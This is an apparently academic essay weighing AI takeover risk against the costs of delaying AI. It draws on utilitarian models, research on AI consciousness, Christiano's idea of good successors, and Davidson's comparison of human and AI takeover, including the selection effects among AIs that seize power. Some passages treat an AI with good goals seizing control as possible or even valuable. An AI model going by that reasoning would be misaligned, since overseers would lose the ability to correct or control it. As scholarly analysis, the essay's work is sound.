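A government that delays AI leaves people with the threats they already faced, but if it uses force to stop a company from releasing cures, it looks more like someone holding back a lifeguard than a bystander failing to swim out. The comparison favours the company only if the rescue is safe for other people. We may hold back a lifeguard whose motorboat would hit a crowd of bathers, at least if the danger is large enough compared with the rescue. A government that lets developers go ahead, by contrast, fails to protect its citizens from a danger that somebody else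 creates, which can be a serious failure without being a killing.

Nobody can apply a constraint against killing to every death an act contributes to. Even helping an old lady across the road, to use Greaves's example, has large unforeseeable effects, some of them harmful. Mogensen and MacAskill argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that if constraints on doing harm covered such effects, we ought to do as little as possible. A workable constraint has to be limited to more direct or foreseeable threats. Developers foresee the danger of a takeover well enough to discuss it, so this limit doesn't obviously excuse them.

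Consent could make a difference, since we may expose people to risks they accept. But Häggström doubts that the medical idea of informed consent can work for a whole planet, and he doesn't want to give everyone a veto. He thinks developers instead need democratic approval from voters who understand the danger.

They don't seem to have permission yet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Although a poll in one country isn't a vote, and few respondents can have weighed the deaths that delay might cause, these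 results don't amount to permission.

### Ranking the four outcomes

The three moral views rank the four outcomes from the first section very differently. The table assumes that the successors in (b) have good lives, that the people in (d) live decently, and that the AIs there use the rest of the universe for nothing of value. The last column ranks the outcomes by how seriously someone acts wrongly in them, because a constraint applies to acts. Rank 1 is the best outcome or, in the last column, the least wrong.

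| Outcome | Total utilitarianism | Person-affecting view | Strong constraint against killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Asteroid ends complex life | Joint 3 | Joint 2 | 1 (nobody acts wrongly) |
| (b) AIs kill everyone, conscious successors | 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 |
| (c) AIs kill everyone, unconscious successors | Joint 3 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 |
| (d) People live on without power | 2 | 1 | 2 (a seizure of power, but no killing) |

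A total utilitarian prefers the massacre in (b) to an outcome in which nobody dies in the takeover. Many people will take this as a reason to reject total utilitarianism. A utilitarian can reply that we would find the ranking less shocking if we could picture the trillions of lives in (b) as vividly as the victims.

These rankings depend on the assumptions. If the AIs in (d) also created huge numbers of flourishing minds, a total utilitarian would rank (d) equal to or above (b). If those AIs tormented the survivors, (d) could rank last on the person-affecting view. If the successors in (b) were miserable, a total utilitarian and anyone who accepts the Asymmetry would rank (b) last.

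The last column also shows why a constraint can't replace a theory of value. On the constraint alone, (a) involves no wrong, but that doesn't justify letting an asteroid hit the Earth. People who accept constraints also need a view about outcomes to decide how hard to try to prevent disasters that nobody causes.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

A thoughtful person might give some credence to all of these views. One response is to follow whichever seems most likely. Greaves and Ord object that if you divide your credence among many theories, the most likely one might have only 10% of it, and by following it you could choose an option that you are 90% sure is much worse than another.

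Greaves and Ord investigate a method that treats moral uncertainty like any other kind. For each option, you multiply its value under each moral theory by your credence in that theory, then add up the results. Theories with higher stakes have more influence on the result, and under total utilitarianism the stakes grow with the number of possible people.

They illustrate this with a sacrifice that would cost everyone alive 0.1% of their lifetime well-being and cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people in each century. The sacrifice costs the equivalent of seven million present lives:

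$$0.001 \times 7 \times 10^{9} = 7 \times 10^{6}$$

In expectation, it makes possible 700 million future ones:

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{4} \times 7 \times 10^{9} = 7 \times 10^{8}$$

The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. The sacrifice is therefore justified if one's credence in the total view is more than about 1% of one's credence in the person-affecting view.

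The ten-year delay gives a more lopsided result. On a person-affecting view, it might cause a net loss of 598 million lives, if AI would have prevented every death. Suppose that humanity never leaves the Earth and that the future holds $10^{17}$ lives. If $d$ is 0.5, removing one percentage point of takeover risk gains $5 \times 10^{14}$ lives on the total view. This gain outweighs that loss for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about a millionth of their credence in the person-affecting view. If $d$ is $-0.5$, the total view counts just as strongly against the delay.

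A theory may seem to prevail here only because it assigns the largest stakes. Greaves and Ord compare this worry to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you an unimaginable reward for your wallet and you can't rule out that the promise is true. But they think an honest inquirer's credence in total utilitarianism and its close relatives should probably be at least 1%, which makes the case more like insuring a house against a small but realistic risk. They also accept that some readers will see the result as a reason to give up the method.

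The method requires a common scale for different theories. Greaves and Ord's calculation assumes that both views assign the same value to improving an existing person's life and disagree only about who else counts. Another approach is to rescale the theories to give them equal influence, for example by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size in each. If the only options are to delay or not, this approach selects the one favoured by the more credible theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses a related method called variance voting, which equalises how widely each theory's values are spread. Such methods make it much harder for the total view to dominate, though some still allow it.

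Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that views that include the Asymmetry have unlimited stakes, as total utilitarianism does. Suppose 1% of future people would be as miserable as the other 99% would be happy. The total view then counts the future as a net gain of 98% of its population, while a strict Asymmetry counts it as a loss of 1%. The future's expected value is positive if you find the two views equally likely, but negative if you are more than 98 times as confident in the Asymmetry. With more misery, or more weight on suffering, it becomes negative at a lower level of confidence in the Asymmetry.

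Critical-level views, on which adding a person is good only if their life is better than some set level above zero, raise a similar complication. Greaves and Ord show that if you have 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of $\alpha$, you should act as though you had 50% credence in a critical level of $\alpha/5$. The lives of barely contented AIs might fall below that level, in which case a universe of them would count as worse than an empty one.

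Greaves and Ord set constraints aside because they consider only which outcomes are better. Constraints don't fit easily into a method that adds up value. If killing is infinitely wrong, even a slight credence in the constraint outweighs the whole future, and nobody may take any risk with anyone's life. If killing is only finitely worse than letting die, the total view outweighs the constraint as easily as it outweighs the person-affecting view. Giving each of the three views one vote avoids both extremes. On the ten-year delay, a constraint strong enough to stop developers from taking the risk would support waiting, while a person-affecting view would oppose waiting if AI would soon defeat ageing. The total utilitarian would then have the deciding vote, and would support delay only if $d$ exceeded one in a million.

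## Whether an AI civilisation would contain lives that matter

The size and sign of $d$ depend heavily on whether the AIs in power would be moral patients. If none of them were, and they created no other beings whose lives mattered, the result would be outcome (c), which is as empty as the world after the asteroid. If AIs could have good lives, the future might keep most of its value even if everyone now alive died.

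### Could advanced AIs be conscious?

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if it has subjective experience. Barnett gave two main reasons in 2024 for expecting sophisticated AIs to be conscious. First, many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it probably isn't a rare accident. Second, most theories of consciousness concern how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of. According to global workspace theory, for example, a thought is conscious when it becomes available at once to many specialised processes, such as memory, speech and planning, and this could presumably happen in a computer too. The view that a mental state depends on its role in a system, and not on the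 material, is called functionalism.

The octopus example supports less than Barnett needs, because octopuses and humans both have living bodies and nervous systems. It suggests that *animals* evolve consciousness fairly easily but leaves open whether computers could have it. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who has studied the minds of octopuses and their relatives, thinks computers couldn't be conscious without something much more like a brain. In an interview for Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026), he says that experience requires a nervous system with the large-scale rhythmic activity that shows up on an electroencephalogram. He thinks AI agents can be "cognitively extraordinary, without having the beginnings of an inner life".

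The neuroscientist Anil Seth also ties consciousness to biology. *What the Bio-Essentialists Get Wrong*, a blog post that attacks this position, summarises his argument as saying that you can't separate what a brain does from what it is. Neurons keep themselves alive and regulate their own chemistry while they send signals, so a brain is unlike a computer whose program could run on other hardware. The post objects that nobody has shown that these processes have anything to do with consciousness. That's a fair challenge, but nobody has shown that the right computation is enough for consciousness either, which is a similar problem for functionalists.

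A thought experiment supports the functionalists. In NDTV's *Could Machines Become Conscious?*, the Oxford philosopher Stephen Law asks you to imagine that tiny devices gradually replace all your neurons over a year, each doing exactly what the old neuron did. You go on thinking and talking as before, and it is hard to see when your consciousness would have faded. Seth could reply that a device which did *everything* a neuron does would have to be alive. Even if Law is right, he has shown only that a machine which copies a brain part by part would be conscious, and the AIs that took over might work very differently.

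Some researchers assume functionalism and look for evidence of consciousness in existing AI systems. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a 2026 overview, describes how Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived fourteen indicators from the leading theories and checked AI systems for them. They concluded in 2023, and again in 2026, that no current AI was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that developers could probably build a system with many of the indicators using existing techniques. In forthcoming work by Butlin and Cameron Berg, a coding agent scored only a little below fish and bees on such indicators.

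A high score would still leave room for doubt. According to Semafor's *No AI is conscious yet, but future systems may be*, the writer Scott Alexander complains of a bait-and-switch, because researchers test for things like thinking about one's own thoughts and hope that these go along with feeling something. AIs' claims about themselves don't settle the matter either. When Berg and colleagues strengthened the features linked to deception inside one language model, its claims to have experiences fell to 16% of responses. When they suppressed those features, the claims rose to 96%. This is evidence against the model simply lying when it makes such claims, but it may have learned to make them from human writing.

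None of this research yields a probability that we could put straight into $d$. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) presents the most ambitious attempt, a statistical model that turns expert ratings of a system into a probability that it is conscious. The model covers 13 perspectives on consciousness and more than 200 indicators. But it needs a starting probability, which the researchers centred on one in six. In *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways*, they say they don't endorse the resulting probabilities and have much more confidence in comparisons between systems.

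### What experts and the public expect

Surveys can at least show how much informed people disagree. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in fields such as AI, philosophy and forecasting about "digital minds", meaning computer systems that can have subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a much larger group of AI researchers and a representative sample of American adults. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* reports a more recent American survey. The first three rows of the table show median probabilities, and the last row shows shares of respondents.

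| Who answered | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, early 2025 (Caviola and Saad) | 67 | 90% that digital minds are possible; 20% that one exists by 2030 and 65% by 2100 |
| AI researchers, May 2024 (Dreksler and colleagues) | 582 | 1% that an AI had experiences in 2024; 25% by 2034; 70% by 2100 |
| US adults, May 2024 (Dreksler and colleagues) | 825 | 5% in 2024; 30% by 2034; 60% by 2100 |
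| US participants, reported in 2026 (Down To Earth) | 1,202 | 45% said future AI could never be conscious, 23% that it could, and the rest were unsure |

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The two American surveys are also hard to reconcile. In the 2024 survey, the median member of the public gave only a 25% chance that AI would never have experiences, yet 45% of participants in the later survey said it was impossible for AI to have them. The later survey let people say they were unsure instead of asking for a probability, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap suggests that many people don't have a settled view.

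These are also mostly forecasts that *some* AI will be conscious, whereas $d$ depends on the AIs that would run a civilisation after a takeover. Many AI researchers seem to find highly capable but unconscious machines plausible. Dreksler and colleagues asked them whether AIs would need subjective experience to match humans at various tasks, such as working as a judge or a therapist. No task got a yes from most of the researchers.

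So the evidence falls well short of justifying confidence in either direction. The cognitive scientist Steve Fleming reaches a similar view in *Unconscious by default?* (2026), calling it dubious to say either that AI is of course not conscious or that it probably already is.

### The 70% example

Barnett considered how a critic might use this uncertainty. Suppose you are 70% confident that misaligned AIs would be conscious, and certain that humans are. If the two futures would otherwise contain equally many beings with equally good lives, the AI-run future is worth 70% as much in expectation, and

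$$d = 1 - 0.7 = 0.3$$

A total utilitarian should then accept a delay of up to three million years to reduce takeover risk by one percentage point, so the ten-year delay would be an easy choice.

Barnett replied that AIs might have richer lives than humans. If conscious AIs would create $r$ times as much welfare as humans, then $d = 1 - 0.7r$, which is zero when $r$ is about 1.43 and −0.4 when $r$ is 2. Digital minds could have richer lives because they could run much faster than brains, and their designers could leave out the emotional adaptation that makes human pleasures fade. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was only 7.5%, but ten years is short compared with the billions of years that a civilisation might last.

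Both the critic's calculation and Barnett's reply compare an AI-run future with a future full of biological humans. But if humans keep control, they might copy their own minds into computers or create new digital minds, and these could vastly outnumber biological people. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds to collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. According to figures in the discussion under Barnett's *A reflection on the posts I have written*, 22% of effective altruists agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other nonbiological minds, and 47% disagreed. Among those who ranked AI risk as a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed.

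If the human-run future would also include digital beings, doubt about whether computers can feel anything lowers the expected value of both futures. Suppose the 70% is the chance that computers can be conscious at all, and that AIs would be conscious if computers can be. If half of the beings in the human-run future would be digital, that future is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$ of what it would be worth if computers could certainly be conscious. The AI-run future is still worth 0.7, so $d$ falls to about 0.18. If nine tenths would be digital, $d$ falls to about 0.04.

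Bostrom's figures of $10^{38}$ digital minds and $10^{23}$ biological people make the effect extreme. If humans would fill the supercluster with digital minds whenever such minds could be conscious, and with biological people otherwise, then the doubt about computers gives

$$d \approx \frac{0.3 \times 10^{23}}{0.7 \times 10^{38}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-16}$$

That is far below the one in a million that would justify the ten-year delay. So the possibility that silicon cannot feel gives a total utilitarian who uses the $10^{38}$ figure almost no reason to prevent a takeover.

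The two futures could still differ in which *kinds* of computer mind they contained. Assume that computers can be conscious and that nearly everyone in either future would be digital. Let $p_A$ be the chance that the minds in the AI-run future would be conscious, and $p_H$ the chance for the human-run one. If their numbers and their lives would otherwise be equal,

$$d = 1 - \frac{p_A}{p_H}$$

If $p_H$ and $p_A$ are both 70%, $d$ is zero. If $p_H$ is 90% and $p_A$ is 70%, $d$ is about 0.22. Richer digital lives no longer give AIs an automatic advantage, because humans could create such lives too.

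There is some reason to think $p_H$ would be higher. Anyone who planned to move into a computer would badly want to know whether the copy would feel anything, and would have a reason to fund research on it. They might also insist on a close copy of their brain, which the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey considered the kind of computer system most likely to be conscious. AIs that didn't care about experience would presumably use whatever minds did the work at the lowest cost. If consciousness comes with intelligence, this makes no difference. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that efficient thought doesn't require consciousness, the difference could be very large. But Barnett expects humans to choose their workers by cost too, and they could be wrong about which minds are conscious. If everyone moved into computers that felt nothing, a human-run future would be as empty as outcome (c).

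### If preferences matter without experience

Preference utilitarians can object that consciousness is the wrong thing to look for, because AIs that feel nothing might still get what they want. Barnett, who is sympathetic to this view, points out in *The standard case for delaying AI* (2025) that people who fear AI usually assume it will have preferences, at least in the sense of pursuing goals. If we learned that AIs wouldn't have preferences, we would have less reason to value them but also less reason to expect a takeover.

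Outcome (c) might then be full of value. The AI in Soares's parable, which fills galaxies with puppet shows that nobody enjoys, gets what it wants. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the view. One of Barnett's critics asked whether a thermostat or a plant that grows towards the light has preferences. Barnett answered that future AIs would have far more complex and meaningful preferences, because economic pressure would make them more like people. The critic still thought it an open question whether acting as though you want something is enough to make your wants matter morally.

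Mogensen, in an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. If a mind could see colours without liking, disliking or wanting anything, for example, it might be conscious but not merit moral consideration. This possibility could make a takeover look worse, since even conscious AIs might have no welfare.

The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of about 20%, that a computer could have welfare without experience, although many said they had hardly thought about the question. If we keep the original example's 70% chance that the AIs are conscious, and assume a 10% chance that they would matter even if they weren't, the chance that they are moral patients rises to $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.73$, and $d$ falls only from 0.3 to 0.27.

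Someone who is confident that preferences are what matter still faces the harder problem of how to count them. A single AI that controlled everything might have one enormous goal. If it counts as one satisfied being, its future is worth almost nothing compared with a future of trillions of satisfied people. But if every copy or subordinate AI that shares the goal counts separately, the same future could be worth more than a human one.

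### Futures worse than empty

Conscious AIs wouldn't necessarily be happy. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017) suggested how an AI that was merely indifferent to suffering might create a great deal of it. An AI in control might need vast numbers of worker robots or smaller programs to carry out its plans. Pain probably evolved because it guides behaviour, and since evolution found it, it may be the simplest way to do that. If minds that could feel pain did the work most efficiently, the AI would build those. Humans have some empathy for one another because they evolved in groups, but a single AI with no rivals might have no similar reason to develop any.

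How much suffering an AI civilisation would contain depends on what suffering requires. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create huge numbers of sufferers by accident. If only minds with a particular kind of self-model can suffer, it might create few.

In his debate with Barnett, Shah gave a reason to doubt that AIs would need pain. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pain may have evolved to solve that problem. AIs are usually trained by a separate process that adjusts the system from outside, and the system never receives the reward as an input it could feel. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at about 20%, though he called the number very made-up.

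*The state of AI consciousness research* describes a more recent experiment in which Han, Chalmers and Izmailov used rewards to train language models in a simple maze, and found a pattern of internal activity that tracked how well or badly things were going. When they pushed this pattern in one direction, the models became gloomier and less confident in unrelated tasks. This shows that training by reward can produce broad effects that resemble a good or bad mood, but not that the models felt anything.

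Humans in control could also create suffering on this scale, and the attempt to prevent a takeover might cause some of it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024), Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a computer emulation based on scans of thousands of human brains. To make sure she is safe, the company that makes her puts her in simulated situations without telling her, tricks her into thinking that she has escaped, and erases her memory and adjusts her mind when she makes the wrong choice. We would call this monstrous if it were done to a human. The company could then sell any number of copies of her as cheap labour. Bradley and Saad conclude that we should delay such systems until we have resolved these problems, so concern for AIs can be a reason for delay as well as a reason to doubt the usual case for delay.

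People might not protect digital minds well even after they learned to recognise them. Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for protecting AIs with subjective experience than for protecting animals or the environment. An AI that served its owners perfectly could also cause suffering if its designers had taught it to care only about humans. Of the experts who answered Caviola and Saad's question about welfare, 20% expected digital minds to have more bad than good in their lives ten years after the first one existed, though most expected the balance to be neutral or positive. The question didn't separate human control from AI control, so we can't tell from the answers which would be worse.

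A fairly small share of miserable lives could outweigh all the happy ones. Suppose that a miserable life is ten times as bad as a happy one is good. A future then becomes worse than an empty universe once more than one being in eleven is miserable. If 1% of beings in the human-run future would be miserable and 20% in the AI-run one, the average value of a life would be 0.89 in the former and −1.2 in the latter. The value difference would be

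$$d = 1 - \frac{-1.2}{0.89} \approx 2.3$$

A takeover would then be more than twice as bad as extinction with no successor. If we swap the two shares, the human-run future is instead worse than an empty one, and a total utilitarian would prefer even outcome (c) to it.

Even a modest chance of such a future can raise $d$ a good deal. If the AI-run future would otherwise be as good as ours, a 10% chance that it would be empty adds 0.1 to $d$, and a 10% chance that it would be as bad as ours is good adds 0.2. An equal risk under human control would cancel this increase, so the case for preventing a takeover requires some reason to think that humans would be less likely than AIs to let their workers suffer. Humans can feel pity and know what pain is like, but factory farms show that this doesn't always restrain them.

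## What AIs in control would pursue, compared with humans

Whether an AI civilisation made its workers suffer would depend largely on what the AIs in charge wanted. In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano asked which misaligned AIs we should be happy to see flourish on their own terms. Many people think of AIs as our children, and imagine them spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare AIs to the companies we create, and in a passage that Barnett quotes, he suggests imagining an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and pursuing its own strange version of profit. That might turn out to be valuable in itself, but it isn't obvious that it would.

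Christiano also separated two questions that sympathetic people tend to merge: whether an AI is a moral patient, so that it would be wrong to mistreat it, and whether we should be glad if it got what it wanted. A conscious AI that wanted to cover every planet with warehouses would deserve kindness, but that gives us no reason to let it do so. Christiano thought an AI's aims matter much more for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient. He also worried that developers would soon be able to make AIs that are extremely good at seeming sympathetic, and that anyone who doubted such an AI would look like a moral monster.

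He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI's, which means a value difference $d$ of 0.1 or less.

### A civilisation in a computer

Christiano used a deliberately far-fetched example to show that some misaligned AIs would pass this test. Suppose we simulate the Earth on an enormous computer and rerun evolution until intelligent creatures appear and build a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. We then show them the real world and hand it over. Nobody has aligned these creatures with us, but they came about in much the same way as we did, and it is hard to see why their future would be worth far less than ours. If every civilisation in the universe did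 this, they would all just be exchanging worlds, and each would avoid the 10% risk of extinction.

The problem is that selfish civilisations would keep their own planets and also accept those of others. To address this, Christiano proposed testing the simulated creatures first and handing over control only to those who would do the same for a civilisation they had simulated.

One reader objected that we would welcome these creatures only because we expect their values to be like ours, so they are aligned in the sense that matters, even if nobody designed them to be. That seems right, but the example still shows that an AI could have good aims that nobody succeeded in giving it. However, the example describes a voluntary handover, and AIs that had taken the world by force would be unlikely to be generous.

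Christiano still strongly preferred aligned AI, because it would give humanity more time to think before doing anything irreversible. He saw good successors as a possible plan B. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* similarly argues that developers might be able to give AIs values closer to ours, or at least keep them from having terrible ones, even if those AIs later escape human control. Some morally useful traits might be about as easy to train as obedience.

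### Good lives on purpose and by accident

How much an AI's aims matter depends on where most of the welfare in the future would come from. Greenblatt thinks it would come from people or AIs who set out to create good lives, while Barnett puts more weight on ordinary consumption and its side effects. A small model shows why this matters so much. Suppose that computing power devoted to creating good lives produces 100 times as much welfare as computing power that does ordinary work. If a share $a$ of all computing goes to creating good lives, the value of the future is

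$$100a + (1 - a)$$

If humans would devote 10% of their computing to good lives, the human-run future is worth 10.9. The difference in value between that future and an AI-run one then depends on what AIs would do with their computing.

| Share that AIs devote to good lives | Value of the AI-run future | Value difference $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 5.95 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 0 |
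| 20% | 20.8 | −0.91 |

If deliberate effort produced no more welfare than ordinary work, $d$ would be zero in every row, and it wouldn't matter what anybody wanted.

Greenblatt gave several reasons to expect humans to devote a substantial share of resources to altruism. The richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism, and Greenblatt guesses that this will increase. Altruists could also gain more of the resources they want through trade. Suppose that people who want to create good lives own 10% of wealth, and people who compete for status own the rest. The status-seekers might bid up the price of land on Earth, or of the most beautiful stars, but care little about computing power, so the altruists could buy most of it cheaply. If they ended up with 60% of it, the human-run future in the model would be worth 60.4 instead of 10.9. A civilisation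 of AIs could make the same trades, but only if some were altruists.

Greenblatt expected selfish happiness to add little by comparison, because roughly ten billion humans would be a tiny population by cosmic standards unless somebody wanted to create more. Greenblatt also doubted that AIs would seek pleasant experiences, because current training methods seem more likely to make them care about causing certain outcomes in the world.

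The small number of humans could support Barnett's position. If alignment leaves a small human population extremely rich, a total utilitarian might prefer a much larger population of AIs that each have less. Greenblatt thought that either population's welfare would be negligible compared with the welfare that somebody could create on purpose.

Christiano took a similar view in the discussion of his essay. He expected that if an AI wants certain objects to exist, and those objects happen to be conscious and happy, the resulting value would be too small to matter, because nobody would be trying to increase it.

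AIs with good intentions might also produce little value by our standards. Greenblatt suggested that two civilisations could both try to create good experiences and still disagree about which are best, so that one produced less than a hundredth as much value per unit of computing by the other's standards. In the model, if AIs devoted 20% of their computing to experiences worth a hundredth as much as the ones we would choose, the future would be worth 1, the same as if they had made no effort.

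If Barnett is right that humans would spend nearly everything on themselves, Greenblatt thinks both futures would waste an enormous amount. The best plan might then be to persuade humanity to hand most of its resources to a carefully designed AI with moral views that people broadly accept. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defends a similar plan. It argues that the future will probably be far from ideal by default, so a handover to AIs that reflect on what is good only has to lead to a better future than that. One possible deal would use the space around us according to current human values and distant regions to produce as much value as possible. Humans would have to be in control to make this deal, so the more promising it looks, the greater the loss from a takeover.

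### Whether AIs would care about the right things

Barnett doesn't deny that aims could matter, but he doubts that human aims are especially good by utilitarian standards. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects even misaligned AIs to "largely share our social and moral concepts".

Barnett accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences. Similarly, a skilled con artist may know as much about trust as anybody without caring about it.

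He points out that few people are utilitarians, so other minds could easily match humans' concern for total welfare. He compares this to building pyramids. Humans aren't very interested in pyramids, so we shouldn't be surprised if aliens or AIs were at least as keen on them. Creating many good experiences is also a fairly simple goal, which all sorts of minds might arrive at.

Rohin Shah replied that no human wants as many pyramids as possible, but some humans do want as much welfare as possible. We can therefore ask why those humans want it, and whether the same causes would operate in AIs. Shah thinks an important reason is that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. If AIs lacked either, we should think them less likely to become utilitarians.

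Barnett expects AIs to feel pleasure and pain, and thinks they would at least need to understand what others feel. He doubts that sharing those feelings matters much, because utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, to be more common among people on the autism spectrum, who he says have less of this kind of empathy. Shah finds this comparison almost useless for understanding minds that might not share others' feelings at all, because nearly all humans share them to some extent.

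Shah also reversed some of Barnett's arguments. Barnett suggested that AIs might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as the wish to keep nature as it is. Shah replied that they might equally lack the intuitions that support it, and that an AI with neither wouldn't be a utilitarian. Barnett also suggested that AIs might care more than humans about reproducing, and Shah answered that they might care less, since most humans have at least one child. Barnett thought these reversals left out the best reasons for expecting AIs to do well. In particular, developers are under strong pressure to make AIs behave kindly, and he guessed that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average person.

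Shah's reversals are effective against the claim that AIs would probably do better than humans, but they don't show that AIs would do much worse. For that, Shah relied on the more general argument that a being that differs from us in many ways will probably lack many of our traits, including the uncommon ones that lead people to care about everyone's welfare.

### How much of our values AIs would have to inherit

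In Shah's toy model of this argument, a value such as utilitarianism gets a weight of 1/1,000 under human control and an expected weight of 1/1,000,000 under AIs with random values.

We can include Barnett's answer, that AIs would learn from us, by letting a share $h$ of the AIs' weight fall on humanity's thousand values, spread evenly, and the rest fall evenly on the full million possible values. The AIs then give utilitarianism a weight of

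$$\frac{h}{1{,}000} + \frac{1 - h}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

If the value of a future is proportional to this weight, the value difference is

$$d = 0.999 \times (1 - h)$$

If the AIs inherit half of their values from us ($h$ is 50%), $d$ is about 0.5, as before. It falls to about 0.1 if $h$ is 90% and to about 0.01 if $h$ is 99%. For a total utilitarian, the ten-year delay breaks even when $d$ is one in a million, so the delay would be worthwhile unless the AIs inherited at least about 99.9999% of their values from us.

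Barnett's position is stronger if AIs would care about welfare *more* than humans do. If AIs put half their weight on human values, but within that half give utilitarianism twice the weight that people give it, the two futures are almost equal in value. If they give it three times the weight, $d$ is about −0.5. AIs might give it this much weight because developers choose which human traits to reward and would rather sell an assistant that is kinder than a typical person.

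In the model, a value just outside humanity's thousand also counts for nothing. Someone who believes in the fragility of value would accept this assumption, but others would not.

### When a human takes over

People might not share power in a human-run future. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) considers a person or small group using AI to seize the world, and leans towards thinking this would be worse than AIs seizing it for themselves.

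Davidson's main reason is that humans and AIs learn from different rewards. Selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors to survive, and selfish behaviour still often benefits people. Developers, by contrast, reward AIs for seeming helpful and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Humans are also more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful, and someone who sets out to rule the world is probably more ruthless and self-obsessed than most. Finally, he expects that any AI able to take over would be clever enough to avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats, although a dictator who took advice from AIs could avoid them too.

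Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about how bad a human dictator would be. One argued that almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and that most of what people want, once they have food and shelter, involves other people, whether to be loved by them or to see them cower. Another replied that past tyrants needed some people's help, so they had to treat those people well, but that a dictator with advanced AI wouldn't need anyone and might find artificial companions more charming than human ones.

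A third commenter thought a dictator would make life terrible nearby but would have few strong preferences about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well. Someone replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would also have a reason to seize distant matter for fuel.

Suppose that Davidson is right, and that the future would be worth 1 if people shared control, 0.4 after an AI takeover and 0.3 under a human dictator. If avoiding an AI takeover led to dictatorship 20% of the time, the human-run future would be worth

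$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$$

and $d$ would be about 0.53. The chance of dictatorship would have to be 86% for $d$ to fall to zero. So his conclusion is mainly a reason to fear dictators more, and does little to make an AI takeover acceptable. It would matter much more if the measures that prevented AI takeover also made a coup easier, for example by keeping very powerful AIs obedient to a handful of people.

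### What seizing power reveals

Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does. But we can't use the average AI to predict what would happen after a takeover, because AIs with bad values would be more likely to take over.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that 90% of the AIs developers might build have good values and would create a future worth 0.9, while 10% have bad values and would create one worth 0.1. The average is 0.82. Now suppose that an AI with good values has a 1% chance of seizing power and one with bad values has a 50% chance. Out of 1,000 such AIs, 9 good ones and 50 bad ones would take over, and the average value of their futures would be

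$$\frac{9 \times 0.9 + 50 \times 0.1}{59} \approx 0.22$$

If a human-run future were worth 1, someone who judged by the average AI would put $d$ at 0.18, but the correct figure would be 0.78.

Davidson thinks the selection may be weaker than this, because whether an AI seizes power depends more on its respect for rules and other people's rights than on its long-term goals. An AI with very good goals but no such respect might take over because it wanted to do so much good. A takeover would therefore clearly show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but it would be only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good goals. If 5% of AIs with good values and 10% of those with bad values seized power, 45 good AIs and 10 bad ones would take over, and the average would be about 0.75.

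He accepts that selection still makes him more worried about AI takeover. We know roughly what humans enjoy and how much they vary, but an AI's values could be anything from excellent to completely alien. That leaves more room for very bad values among the AIs that seize power. The same selection applies to humans, since a person who seizes the world is not typical either.

One commenter pointed out a selection effect that works the other way. Extra safety work mostly changes the outcome in borderline cases, where developers nearly aligned the AI, and such AIs are more likely to have kept some human values. If a ten-year delay cuts the risk of takeover from 2% to 1%, the takeovers it prevents may therefore be less bad than the ones that would happen anyway. A total utilitarian should judge the delay by the $d$ of the takeovers it prevents.

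### Evidence from current models

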